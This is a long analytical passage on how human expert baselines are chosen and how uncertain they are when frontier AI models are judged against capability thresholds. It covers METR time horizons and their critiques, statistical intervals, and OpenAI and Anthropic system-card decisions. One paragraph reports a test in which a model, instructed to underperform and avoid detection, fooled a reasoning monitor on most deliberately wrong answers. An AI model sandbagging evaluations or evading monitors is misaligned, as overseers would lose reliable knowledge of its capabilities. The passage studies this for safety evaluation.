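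### Which line for which threshold

The threshold's wording usually implies a particular kind of expert help, and the line should measure that help.

| Line | Question it answers | Threshold it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Average | How often would a randomly chosen expert be right? | A novice gets the advice that an ordinary expert could give |
| Median | Is the model better than the typical expert? | A model does the work of a mid-career employee |
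| 80th percentile | Is the model as good as a strong expert? | A novice gets the advice of a carefully chosen expert |
| Consensus | Is the model as good as a panel that agrees on its answers? | A model replaces a team of advisers |
| Best attempt, or at least one right | Can the model do whatever someone in the group can do? | A model replaces a whole research staff |

OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns novices, who are unlikely to know even one biologist who would help them. The average or median expert score is therefore the natural line. A novice could not assemble a panel of PhD scientists, so a developer that waited for a model to beat such a panel's consensus would wait too long. On the tacit-knowledge test, the consensus line would have placed the models of August 2025 below the threshold, although all of them outscored four-fifths of the experts. OpenAI applied its High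 safeguards to GPT-5 anyway.

For self-improvement, OpenAI's High threshold describes a mid-career research engineer, which again suggests using the median. TasteVal's best-of-three line is too demanding for that threshold. It may be too easy for Anthropic's threshold about replacing all of its research staff, because a company with hundreds of researchers can assign each problem to someone unusually good at it. On average, the best of a hundred people is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of three is only 0.85 above. A company can't always tell in advance who will do best, so the right line for Anthropic's threshold probably lies between the best of three and the best of a hundred.

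Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold concerns a few hundred world-leading specialists, and no summary of an ordinary expert group fits it well. Suppose there are 300 such specialists among 30,000 biologists with relevant PhDs, and they are also the 300 best at the test. They would be the top 1%, which on a bell curve starts 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If the group averages 28.8% with a standard deviation of 12 points, the top 1% starts at a score of 57%, while the 80th percentile is 39%. The 80th percentile of PhD scientists would therefore be 18 points too low for this threshold, though too high for one about novices.

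## Baselines counted in hours of human work

The expert baselines described so far are all test scores. METR uses hours instead. It times skilled people on tasks and estimates how long a task can get before a model fails it more often than not. That length is the model's 50% time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The horizon counts only the person's time, and the model may finish in minutes. METR publishes its current estimates in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates periodically.

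Most people have some idea of what an engineer gets done in two hours, while a score of 48% on a troubleshooting test means little to anyone who hasn't seen the questions. Hours also seem a natural unit for thresholds defined by a job. But the hours come from the people METR timed, so any error in their times carries over to every model's time horizon.

### From timed work to a time horizon

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR assembled 170 tasks. Ninety-seven came from HCAST, its collection of programming, cybersecurity, machine-learning and reasoning problems that take people between a minute and 30 hours. Another 66 were single steps of a programmer's work that take a few seconds, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password. The other seven were the RE-Bench research tasks, which have a fixed eight-hour budget.

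For each task, METR averaged the times of the people who succeeded. It then ran each model about eight times on the task, marked each run as a success or a failure, and fitted a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon (the task time at which p is one half), and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For an invented model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 1, the curve gives a 67% chance of success on a 30-minute task, 33% on a two-hour task and 20% on a four-hour task. The chance reaches 80% at 15 minutes, so the model's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon. In METR's data, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

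Human times enter this formula only through the ratio t/h. If everyone METR timed had taken twice as long, every t and every model's h would double, and the proportional growth from one model to the next would stay the same. Errors that differ between short and long tasks don't cancel like this, and they make models seem to improve faster or more slowly than they do. METR's main finding was that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Because this is a finding about growth, much of the dispute about METR's baselines is about which kind of error they contain.

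### The people METR timed

The 140 baseliners were professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. *Against the METR graph*, a January 2026 critique by Nathan Witkin, quotes the HCAST team's statement that it found the baseliners mainly through METR employees' professional network. Each baseliner attempted about four tasks.

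METR timed more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. Its own staff did the one-step tasks in a web app that could time them to the second. The longer tasks account for 558 attempts, of which 286 succeeded. About 82 of these tasks had at least one successful time, so the length of a typical task is based on the times of three or four people.

HCAST baseliners earned $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses worth another $25 to $150 an hour. Everyone who completed a task got a bonus of half their hourly rate times the average time all baseliners spent on it. The fastest person also got their full hourly rate times that average. If a task took four hours on average, a baseliner earning $100 an hour would get a $200 bonus for completing it and another $400 for being the fastest.

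METR dropped the failed attempts because it had too few attempts per task to estimate how the chance of success grew with time, and because many people seemed to fail for reasons that wouldn't stop a model, such as boredom, interruptions or a lack of the right expertise. It combined the successful times using the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n times. Times of 30, 60 and 120 minutes have a geometric mean of 60 minutes and an ordinary average of 70. The geometric mean gives less weight to one very slow person, and METR found that it predicted the models' results better.

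Where METR had no time from a successful human attempt, a researcher estimated one, sometimes after consulting an expert. In 2025 this applied to 21 tasks. The share of tasks with estimated times grew when METR (2026) enlarged the collection to 228 tasks in January, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts it at 29%. The share is much higher for long tasks. METR increased the number of tasks rated at eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but the number of these with measured human times fell from six to five.

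Even the five long tasks with human baselines may not have measured completion times. METR doesn't name them, but they may be the RE-Bench tasks, since it counted five of those in the new collection in March 2026. METR rates the RE-Bench tasks at eight hours because that was the time limit, not because people finished in eight hours. If these are the same five tasks, every task length above eight hours in the collection is an estimate.

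### The case that the times are too long

Witkin argues that METR's human times are inflated, which makes models look more capable than they are. He also objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that models may have seen some of the solutions in training, but he considers the baselines the worse problem. He argues that a few people per task, drawn from one organisation's contacts, can't represent software engineers in general, let alone "humans", the word METR used when it announced the results.

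Witkin also thinks the hourly rate encouraged people to take their time, since only one person per task could win the speed bonus. A rough calculation from the pay figures is consistent with this. On the four-hour task, four equally quick people each have a one-in-four chance of the $400 bonus, worth $100 on average, which is also the pay for one extra hour of work. A baseliner with nothing else to do therefore earns more on average by working slowly if that adds more than an hour, even with no chance of the bonus.

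Witkin's argument that hourly pay lengthened the times holds only if the baseliner would otherwise have earned nothing in that time. Someone who can start another task earns the same $100 and gets a new chance at both bonuses. METR reports that its contractors left tasks to try others, so hourly pay probably lengthened the times less than Witkin supposes. Neither he nor METR measured the effect.

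Witkin relies heavily on the 5- to 18-fold gap in completion time between METR's hired programmers and its own maintainers, which he takes as near-proof that the baselines are inflated, possibly by a lot. But the comparison covers only four small changes, and the hired programmer did one of them in a slightly different form.

| Maintainer's time | Hired programmer's time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 14 |
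| 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 |
| 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 19 |
| 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 6 |

A fixed amount of extra time fits these results better than a fixed multiple. Adding 80 minutes to each maintainer's time predicts the hired programmer's time to within 16 minutes. The 80 minutes could be the time needed to get to know an unfamiliar project. If this addition is the same for larger changes, a job that takes a maintainer eight hours would take a newcomer nine hours and twenty minutes, or 17% longer. Four tasks, three of which took the maintainer the same amount of time, can't establish this or justify applying an 18-fold gap to tasks that take a day.

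METR researchers watched recordings of 50 attempts and found another source of extra time, which mostly affects short tasks. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, baseliners spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Witkin cites this as evidence that baseline times are inflated, and for short tasks he is probably right. But removing this extra time would make the short tasks shorter and leave the long ones almost unchanged, so the gap between the horizons of early and recent models would grow and measured progress would be faster.

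Witkin expects the opposite. He argues that the times for very short tasks can't fall much, whereas an engineer with the right expertise might need only a fraction of the listed time for a long one. A better sample would then reduce the times for long tasks most, and models' progress would look slower. This is plausible for tasks where knowing the right technique saves hours. METR has too few measured times for long tasks to show which effect is larger.

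Witkin's complaint about the error bars is correct. METR computes its confidence intervals by resampling task families, tasks and model runs, but keeps the human times fixed. The intervals therefore leave out uncertainty about the human baseline, as TasteVal's do.

### The case that the times are too short

Other features of the same baselines have the opposite effect. Baseliners who saw that a task would take a long time had a reason to give up and try for bonuses on other tasks, and METR reports that many did. Epoch AI uses this to explain why the baseliners' success rate fell from nearly 100% on four-second tasks to about 50% on one-hour tasks.

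METR also fitted its curve to the baseliners, as if they were a model. Their 50% horizon was about 1.5 hours, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. METR considers this figure artificially low because of the pay scheme and warns against comparing it directly with the models' horizons. Such a comparison would put OpenAI's o3, which had a horizon of 110 minutes in the same paper, ahead of the people whose times define the scale.

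Leaving out people who give up makes a task look shorter, because slow people are the most likely to give up. Suppose four people attempt a task. Two finish, one after 2 hours and one after 4.5. The others give up, one after 3 hours and one after 8. The geometric mean of the two successful times is 3 hours.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when patients leave a trial early, also counts the two people who didn't finish. After 2 hours, three of the four people (75%) haven't finished. One gives up at 3 hours, which shows only that they needed more than that. At 4.5 hours, one of the two people still working finishes, which halves the estimated unfinished share to 37.5%. The typical person therefore needs about 4.5 hours, 50% longer than METR's method gives. This assumes that people who give up are as capable as those who carry on. METR dropped the failures partly because it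 doubted that they reflected the difficulty of the tasks.

*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* points out that most attempts were limited to about eight hours. If one task takes people anywhere from 1 to 10 hours and another takes anywhere from 1 to 100, with every time in the range equally likely, both get a measured time (a geometric mean) of about 4 hours, because only attempts that succeed within eight hours count. Without the limit, the geometric means would be 4.8 and 39 hours. Only about 7% of people would finish the second task in time, so METR would probably have no successful attempt and would have to estimate its length.

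Those estimates may be too high. The contributor had to recruit a tester, and both of them earned more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor trusts the number they reported but considers the incentive a problem. METR's data also lists 18 hours for the easy version of this task and 10 hours for the hard version.

If the times are too low for measured tasks, which are mostly short, and too high for estimated tasks, which are mostly long, the two errors stretch the scale and exaggerate progress. To test this, the contributor repeated METR's analysis without the estimated tasks. The trend barely changed and still led to month-long tasks before 2030, probably partly because models at the time failed most of the estimated tasks, so the exact length of those tasks hardly affected the curves. The contributor warned that this might not hold for more capable models.

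### How much of the trend survives

Thomas Kwa of METR, a main author of the original paper, answered the method's critics in January 2026. He accepts that other reasonable conventions could change the horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. Top engineers would be faster than METR's baseliners, counting failed attempts would lengthen the task times, and using an ordinary average would raise them by about 25%. He writes that he has no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, published as 4 hours 49 minutes, is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

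Kwa defends the trend, noting that random noise in the human times hardly affected it in METR's analysis. He also argues that because the task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, even an error that grew with task length wouldn't change the doubling time much.

A worked example supports him. Suppose METR estimates the shortest tasks correctly but rates the longest ones five times too long, with the error growing steadily in between. The longest tasks would then be 2,000 times as long as the shortest, instead of 10,000 times. That is 3.3 powers of ten instead of 4, so progress would be about 17% slower than it looks, and a doubling time of 196 days would become about 240. If the longest tasks were rated 18 times too long, the doubling time would be about 285 days, which is still less than a year.

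Errors in the estimated lengths of long tasks have a larger effect on trends measured over shorter periods. Kwa, citing his colleague Tom Cunningham, notes that most of the longer tasks have no baselines, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025. In METR's January figures, the horizon is 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, from November, which is a doubling every 3.7 months. If the one-hour tasks are right but the five-hour tasks really take half as long, Opus 4.5's horizon is about 160 minutes and the doubling time is 6.4 months. That is close to the long-run trend, so most of the acceleration between these two models would disappear.

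METR's March 2026 analysis found that 80% of single baseline attempts fell within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of estimates fell within a factor of four. Averaging four attempts reduces the first factor to about 1.6, but tasks whose length is only estimated usually have no attempts to average.

Random errors in the listed times don't cancel out for the longest tasks. These tasks include a disproportionate number whose times were overestimated, just as the top scorers on a short exam include a disproportionate number of lucky ones. Models succeed on them more often than they would on tasks that really took that long, which lengthens their measured horizon. METR tried to correct for this with Claude Opus 4.6. It also recalculated the horizon without the publicly available tasks, including all of RE-Bench.

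| METR's analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Corrected for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 h 20 min |

METR stresses that the noise correction is very uncertain, and it can't rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%. The correction made no substantial difference for models before Opus 4.5, so Kwa's claim that random noise barely matters was sound for the older models that make up most of the long-run trend, but not for the latest ones. The public tasks made a large difference because Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5 on RE-Bench, so a few tasks can change the estimated horizon by 40%.

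Even with more accurate human times, hours would not be a uniform scale of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian assumed that METR's times were right and used the results of 26 AI models to estimate how hard each task was for AI. Difficulty rose with human time overall but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look equal on METR's graph. Time spent reading instructions could be part of the explanation, since it makes easy and moderately hard tasks take people similar amounts of time.

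METR's human sample is small and comes from one network, as Witkin says, and METR's intervals understate the uncertainty, but he goes too far in concluding that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from the benchmark. He is also wrong that nobody could calculate intervals for the baselines. METR has since used tasks that several people completed to estimate the noise, and it could allow for people who did several tasks by resampling people as well as tasks. No interval would correct for bias from the way METR recruited participants, but that bias would have to be far larger on long tasks than on short ones to undo exponential growth over seven years.

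The exact doubling time is less certain. In January 2026, METR shortened its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days, mostly because it changed its task collection. The update raised the estimated horizon of GPT-5 by 55% and lowered that of an early GPT-4 version by 57%. Estimates for recent models are probably reliable only to within a factor of about two. That is enough to distinguish a model that does one-hour tasks from one that does ten-hour tasks, but not to decide whether a model has passed an eight-hour threshold.

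Timing more people on long tasks would help. Four successful attempts at each of the 26 unmeasured tasks would take at least 832 hours. If half of all attempts failed after taking just as long, the total would be 1,664 hours, or about $166,000 at $100 an hour before bonuses. METR would also have to let people work past eight hours. In a reply to the HCAST contributor, one of the original paper's authors said METR had spent over $150,000 on baselines, so measuring the long tasks would cost at least as much again.

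### Thresholds that name a job

Hours seem well suited to a threshold such as Anthropic's former one about automating entry-level AI research, but a model with a time horizon of a month of work could still be a poor employee. METR uses one month, or 167 hours, as a milestone, partly because new employees start to be useful after about that long. A model with a 167-hour horizon would fail half of its month-long tasks, and Kwa notes that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. METR's tasks are also all self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others.

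Epoch AI gives the example of everyday email. Models write good emails but lack context, such as whether the sender wants the job on offer, when the sender is free, or what the sender and recipient agreed last week. An entry-level researcher's work also depends on this kind of context. A baseline for the job would need to include it, which a test that anyone can attempt from written instructions can't do.

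A developer can make a test more like the real job by using work its own staff have done. METR did this on a small scale with issues from its own repository, using models from 2024. One issue, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes, but the models failed it in all 30 runs. Maintainers marked the solutions as if they were reviewing a colleague's work. METR also tried using contractors as markers, but their marks correlated at only 50–60%, compared with 88–91% for the maintainers'. So people who know the project judge the work most reliably, and outside evaluators would find it hard to check a developer's marks.

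Developers often estimate how long their internal tasks would take an expert. If these estimates are as noisy as METR's, a task rated at 40 hours could easily take an expert 10 hours or 160. Tasks that a computer can score are the most convenient to use, but they may make the model look more capable than it is. METR notes that Opus 4.6 seems particularly good at optimisation tasks, where it has to improve a measurable quantity, and cites the AI research tasks in Anthropic's system card for the model as examples.

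Anthropic relied mainly on a staff survey when it judged Opus 4.6 against the entry-level research threshold in February 2026. According to the system card, the model had reached the top of most of the automated tests, so the tests could no longer rule out that it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic asked 16 staff members whether better tools could make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, and none of them thought so.

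Anthropic's staff know the work better than any outsider, and they can consider things no test covers, such as whether the model notices that a project is going in the wrong direction. But the 16 people gave their opinion of the model and did not provide a human baseline. They also work for the company that wanted to release the model.

Sixteen negative answers are hard to interpret. If the 16 were a random sample of the staff, the result would be compatible with up to 17% of all staff answering yes, since 0.83¹⁶ is about 5%. That would be reassuring if the threshold depended on a majority view, but it depends on what the model can do, and the person who has learned to use it best might see that before anyone else. A survey of 16 people could easily miss that person, whose yes could be stronger evidence than fifteen noes from colleagues.

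A direct comparison would be better but expensive. Suppose new hires complete 60% of week-long research tasks to an acceptable standard and the model completes 45%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference, each side would need to attempt about 170 tasks. The hires' share alone would take one person more than three years. Twenty new hires could finish it in about nine weeks, but the tasks would need to be real, and experienced staff would have to mark every result without knowing whether a hire or the model produced it.

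This comparison would no longer show whether a model had reached Anthropic's threshold, which is now about replacing its entire research staff or doubling the pace of AI progress. To estimate how much a model speeds up research, Kwa suggests recording how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking the model's output and writing code themselves, perhaps from screen recordings or the logs of their coding software. A developer could collect this data from its own researchers before a model comes close to the threshold, and use it alongside their opinions of the model.

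## Judging a model that scores near the line

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.5% on ProtocolQA Open-Ended, the test about errors in published laboratory procedures. That was slightly above the 42% median of the 19 scientists who supplied the human baseline and clearly below OpenAI's line of 54%. With only 108 questions, a single attempt has a standard error of almost five points, so Sol's lead over the median could be luck.

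When a model scores near the line, the developer can calculate an interval for the difference between the score and the line, then recompute the line using every method it would be willing to defend. If the verdict stays the same, no further analysis is needed. If it changes, the developer can treat the line as crossed, test more experts, or look for another kind of evidence.

### A hypothetical model at 39%

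In this hypothetical example, a developer's line is 36.4%, the 80th percentile of the invented group of twelve biologists, and a model averages 39% over ten runs of the same 156-question test.

It is a mistake to put an interval on the model's score alone, because that leaves out the uncertainty in the experts' scores. If the ten runs give similar results, the interval might be 38% to 40%, and the model would seem to be safely past the line. The intervals in the GPT-5 card are of this type. OpenAI calculated them by resampling the model's attempts at each problem, and warned that they can be too narrow because they don't fully reflect differences between problems.

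To account for variation among the experts, the developer bootstraps the difference between the model's score and the line, redrawing the twelve experts each time. The middle 95% of the differences runs from about −12 to +11 points. The line is above 39% in roughly a third of the redrawn groups.

The developer should also redraw the questions, using the same ones for the model and the experts each time. Checking whether two separate intervals overlap is a poor substitute. Two scores with standard errors of 3 points each have overlapping 95% intervals whenever they are less than 11.8 points apart. But the difference between them has a standard error of 4.2 points, so a gap of 9 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

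The next step is to recompute the line. All of the lines below come from the same twelve people.

| Line | Value | Model at 39% |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 28% | 11 points above |
| Average | 28.8% | 10.2 points above |
| 80th percentile, first spreadsheet function | 36.4% | 2.6 points above |
| 80th percentile, assuming a bell curve | 39% | level |
| 80th percentile, if better pay had raised every score by 3 points | 39.4% | 0.4 points below |
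| 80th percentile, second spreadsheet function | 39.8% | 0.8 points below |
| Best score | 53% | 14 points below |

Which of these lines the developer can defend depends on the threshold. If the threshold is about novices getting the advice of an ordinary expert, the median and the average are the natural choices, and the model is at least ten points above both. The interval on its lead over the average runs from about 3 to 18 points if it accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of experts. Accounting for the choice of questions too would lower the bottom of the interval to about zero, but the model is still probably better than the average expert, so the developer should treat the line as crossed.

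If the threshold calls for a strong expert, the 80th percentile is the right statistic, and whether the model reaches it depends on which spreadsheet function calculates the percentile and how well the experts were motivated. The developer could test more people, but estimating the 80th percentile to within 2.6 points takes about 170 experts, who would cost about $442,000 at ten minutes a question and $100 an hour.

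Whether that is worth paying depends on what happens when a model crosses. Let C be the cost of putting safeguards on a model that didn't need them, and L the expected cost of releasing a model without safeguards that did. If p is the probability that the model is past the line, applying the safeguards is the better choice when

p > C / (C + L)

If L is twenty times C, the cut-off is about 5%. In the example, the model scores above the line in about two-thirds of the redrawn groups, so a rough estimate of p is two-thirds. Further testing would change the decision only if it brought p below 5%, so the developer should apply the safeguards without paying for more tests.

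The calculation is different for a threshold like OpenAI's Critical level, where crossing can mean halting development. If a needless halt is as bad as a missed crossing, the cut-off is 50%, and 170 more experts could easily move p across it.

### Converting the error into months

A baseline error matters less if models will soon be past the line under any baseline. For tests scored in hours of human work, the delay is easy to calculate. If the time horizon doubles every d months and the human times are k times too long, models reach a given horizon later than they appear to by

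delay = d × log₂(k)

METR's January 2026 estimate of the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days, or a little over four months, and its long-run estimate was about seven months.

| Human times too long by a factor of | Delay if horizons double every 4 months | Delay if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1.3 months | 2.3 months |
| 2 | 4 months | 7 months |
| 5 | 9 months | 16 months |
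| 18 | 17 months | 29 months |

The last two factors are the low and high ends of the gap METR found between its own maintainers and the programmers it hired. METR's critics cite this gap as evidence that its baselines are inflated. Even if the whole scale were wrong by a factor of 18, models improving at the faster pace would reach any given horizon less than a year and a half later. That delay is short for a legislature but would span several releases at OpenAI, which published cards for new or updated models in March, April, July, August and September 2026.

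The table assumes that the error is the same at all task lengths. If hired programmers instead lose a fixed 80 minutes getting to know a project, which also fits METR's comparison, they take 17 times as long as they should on a five-minute job but only 1.17 times as long on an eight-hour one. A threshold set at eight hours would then be off by less than a month.

Errors that grow with task length have the opposite effect, because they also make progress look faster than it is. Suppose the one-hour estimates are right but the tasks estimated at eight hours take four. Models that seemed to go from one hour to eight in a year went only from one to four, so their doubling time is six months instead of four. At that rate, they need another six months to reach eight hours.

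Chance variation in the model's results can be just as large. METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5, as OpenAI reported it, was 2 hours 15 minutes, with an interval from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes. The top of that range is about four times the bottom, or eight months of progress at the faster pace. The interval doesn't include uncertainty about the human times.

For a test scored in percent, the developer converts the error from points to months by dividing it by the points models gain per month. On the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio measured 41.4% for GPT-5 in July 2025 and 52.0% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint in April 2026, a gain of about 1.2 points a month. Between its April and July 2026 cards, OpenAI raised its virology line from 22.1%, the experts' average, to 31%, roughly their 80th percentile. At 1.2 points a month, that change would equal more than seven months of progress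 for a model near the line, but GPT-5 had already scored above both lines.

A gap in points can't be converted into time when scores aren't rising. On ProtocolQA, OpenAI's best scores in July, August and September 2026 were 43.5%, 44.1% and 41.4%. A model might take a year to cover the 12 points between the median and the line, or it might never cover them.

### Four tests, from GPT-5 to Astra

OpenAI's system cards since August 2025 have used the same four tests for its High threshold in biology, so they record a series of decisions about models that scored near expert baselines.

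GPT-5 scored 19 points above the virology line, but below every line on ProtocolQA and between two lines on the test of tacit laboratory knowledge. It scored above the lines that OpenAI now uses on at most two of the four tests. OpenAI nevertheless treated it as High. The company described the model as "on the cusp" and said its main reason was to be ready for more capable updates. A false alarm has some value if the developer will soon need the safeguards anyway, which lowers C in the formula above.

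By March 2026, the tacit-knowledge result depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. Models often decline to answer questions about dangerous biology, so counting refusals as wrong understates what they know. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), three models beat the 80% consensus only if every refusal counted as correct. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 83.8% with refusals credited and 65% without, so it refused about 19% of the questions. Leaving those questions out, as SecureBio does on some of its tests, gives 65/81.2, or almost exactly 80%.

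The safest practice is to publish both the raw score and the score with refusals credited. If both are on the same side of the line, refusals don't affect the verdict. The table shows how far OpenAI's best-scoring model was from each line in the July card, in *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), and in *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Figures in brackets and all scores on the tacit-knowledge test include credit for refusals.

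| Test and line | GPT-5.6, July | GPT-5.6, August | GPT-6 Astra, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology, 31% | +24.5 | above | +24.8 (+32.1) |
| ProtocolQA, 54% | −10.5 | −9.9 | −12.6 (−8.6) |
| Tacit knowledge, 80% | +4.1 | +3.0 | above |
| TroubleshootingBench, 36.4% | +11.6 | above | +12.0 (+27.1) |

No plausible change in the baseline would erase the virology lead. The tacit-knowledge lead is less secure, because a score of 84% on 60 questions has a standard error of almost five points. OpenAI suggested that noise might explain why GPT-5.6 scored lower than GPT-5.5 on the tacit-knowledge test and on TroubleshootingBench. Since GPT-5.5 scored higher, it must have passed the TroubleshootingBench line by more than 11.6 points in April.

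ProtocolQA is the only test whose line no model has passed. But its median score of 42% suits a threshold about novices better, and GPT-5.6 Sol was 1.5 points above that median in July and 2.1 above it in August. Astra was 0.6 points below it, or 3.4 above with refusals credited. Depending on the line used, these models are either clearly below expert level on this test or about equal to it.

OpenAI combines the tests by "majority rule", counting how many are above their lines. In August, it skipped one of three tests for the Critical threshold because the other two were already below their lines, so the third couldn't change the outcome. Counting reduces chance errors. If each of three tests has an independent 20% chance of giving the wrong verdict, the majority is wrong only about 10% of the time. But counting doesn't reduce errors the tests share, such as those from recruiting the same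 kind of convenience sample for every test. With shared errors, the majority is still wrong about 20% of the time.

For High, the count in July, August and September was three out of four. If refusals on the tacit-knowledge test had not earned credit, the count might have been two, which is not a majority. OpenAI would probably have reached the same verdict, since it had already treated GPT-5 as High with a count of no more than two. The expert lines have mostly supported decisions to be cautious and have not yet been the reason for reversing one.

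In March, OpenAI treated GPT-5.4 Thinking as High in cybersecurity because the model met all three of the company's warning lines, so OpenAI could not rule out High capability. It described strong results on all three tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for High. In August, OpenAI kept the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna at High although Luna missed the line on one of the three, a test of attacks on web applications.

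Anthropic decided a close case the other way in February 2026. Automated tests could no longer show that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold for AI research, so Anthropic relied on a survey of 16 staff members and concluded that the model had not crossed it. OpenAI required evidence that a model was below the threshold, while Anthropic accepted the opinions of its own staff as that evidence. Anthropic's approach is harder to defend because such a small survey can rule out little.

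A low score also deserves less trust than a high one, since a model can perform below its ability but not far above it. The Astra card describes a test in which OpenAI told the model to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong. Astra was following instructions, so the test is no evidence that it would underperform unprompted. But the 16-point drop is larger than most of the gaps in the table, and OpenAI concedes that it would probably not catch such behaviour reliably.

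### Where the baseline still decides the verdict

On written biology tests, the quality of the expert baseline now matters little. In SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.6, the best configuration scored 60.0% on molecular biology and 68.4% on human pathogens. Experts scored 32.4% and 30.8%, according to the GPT-5 card. Other experts would have to do almost twice as well on the first test, and more than twice as well on the second, to match the model. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first model to outscore every expert on the virology test, according to SecureBio, and the GPT-5.5 checkpoint was the second.

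Tasks for AI agents are different because few people have attempted them. One SecureBio task is to program a pipetting robot to join pieces of DNA. In the GPT-5 card, a version of GPT-5 without refusal training scored 0.15 ± 0.02, and the human baseline was 0.22 ± 0.06. If those margins are standard errors, the 95% interval on the difference runs from 0.19 below the humans to 0.05 above them, so the result doesn't show which is better. By April 2026, the GPT-5.5 checkpoint had passed the median expert on this group of tasks.

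SecureBio's ABLE benchmark has nine tasks in which an agent uses specialised biological AI models to design proteins, but SecureBio has expert scores for only three. On one of those three, the checkpoint began every run with a refusal, although it often went on to give part of the answer. Excluding refusals leaves no runs of that task to compare with the experts. On the other six tasks, SecureBio can compare models only with one another.

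OpenAI set some of its lines for biological design by asking experts what score would be worrying, without having them take the test. One test asks a model to pick the one protein out of five that binds to a target. In April 2026, OpenAI set the line for this test at 50%, reasoning that biological experiments are costly and that errors build up over many steps. In July, after a survey of 20 independent experts, it lowered that line to 30% and raised the line for a DNA design test from 80% to 90%.

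A model that scored 40% on proteins would have been below the line in April and above it in July, while one that scored 85% on DNA would have gone from above to below. Neither change affected GPT-5.5, which had scored 0.4% on proteins and 13.8% on DNA. In September, OpenAI announced that it was retiring both tests. If models' scores rise quickly on the replacement tests, which side of the line a model falls on could depend heavily on the opinions used to set it.

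Cybersecurity has even fewer human scores. OpenAI chose the 63 hacking challenges in its July card because GPT-5.3-Codex rarely solved them, so the set's difficulty reflects what was hard for one model. In the March card's simulated network attacks, a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts, so a model that succeeds in 5% of attempts has a 56% chance of passing. GPT-5.4 Thinking passed 11 of the 15 scenarios and GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12, a difference that could easily be due to luck. A human baseline would be useful, but the developer would have to give the human teams 16 attempts as well, or compare humans and models by success rate per attempt.

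A comparison with an earlier model can sometimes replace an expert baseline. OpenAI compared GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model specialised in biology, with GPT-5.5, and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 did at least as well on all the listed tests except virology. If the earlier model already has High safeguards, a similar score is a good reason to give the new one the same safeguards, and the developer doesn't have to recruit experts. The method can't show when a model has reached the next threshold, and it carries over any mistake made in judging the earlier model.

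### Trials with novices

In its July and September cards, OpenAI wrote that laboratory studies of how much its models help people might eventually change its High classification. Such studies test the novice threshold directly, without using expert performance as a proxy.

Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial of this kind in February 2026. They assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with or without AI, and on the main outcome 5.2% succeeded with AI and 6.6% without it. The trial used models from mid-2025, when GPT-5 and its predecessors already scored far above the expert average on the virology test. The simplest explanation for both results is that the novices could not turn good written advice into successful experiments.

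But the control group in a trial is also a human baseline, and this one was small. The percentages fit four successes among 77 people with AI and five among 76 without. If two of those five had failed, the control group's success rate would have been 3.9%, lower than the AI group's. The 95% interval on the difference runs from about 10 points worse with AI to 7 points better. An improvement of 7 points would have roughly doubled the success rate, so the trial is compatible both with the models being useless to novices and with the models helping them substantially.

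This result doesn't change the decision of a developer that applies safeguards unless it can rule out the danger. A study would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. Even then, the models it tested would be several releases old by the time it came out.

SecureBio used a faster method on the GPT-5.5 checkpoints. Three of its scientists, with 36 years of combined laboratory experience, spent about 22 hours questioning the models. They found that the models discussed dangerous topics conceptually but withheld practical detail. Such answers would probably be of limited help to novices but still useful to experienced people. These findings are evidence of how the models behave as released more than of their capabilities, and SecureBio did not systematically test how easily a determined user could get around the refusals.

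A trial can also yield more information from the same number of people by measuring an easier outcome. When only one person in fifteen completes the whole procedure, almost all the results are the same. If the outcome is a single step that half the control group manages, about 90 people per group are enough to detect a rise to 70%. The researchers would then have to argue that the step matters for the threat, but they could finish the trial while people still used the model.

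## Reporting a baseline and checking someone else's

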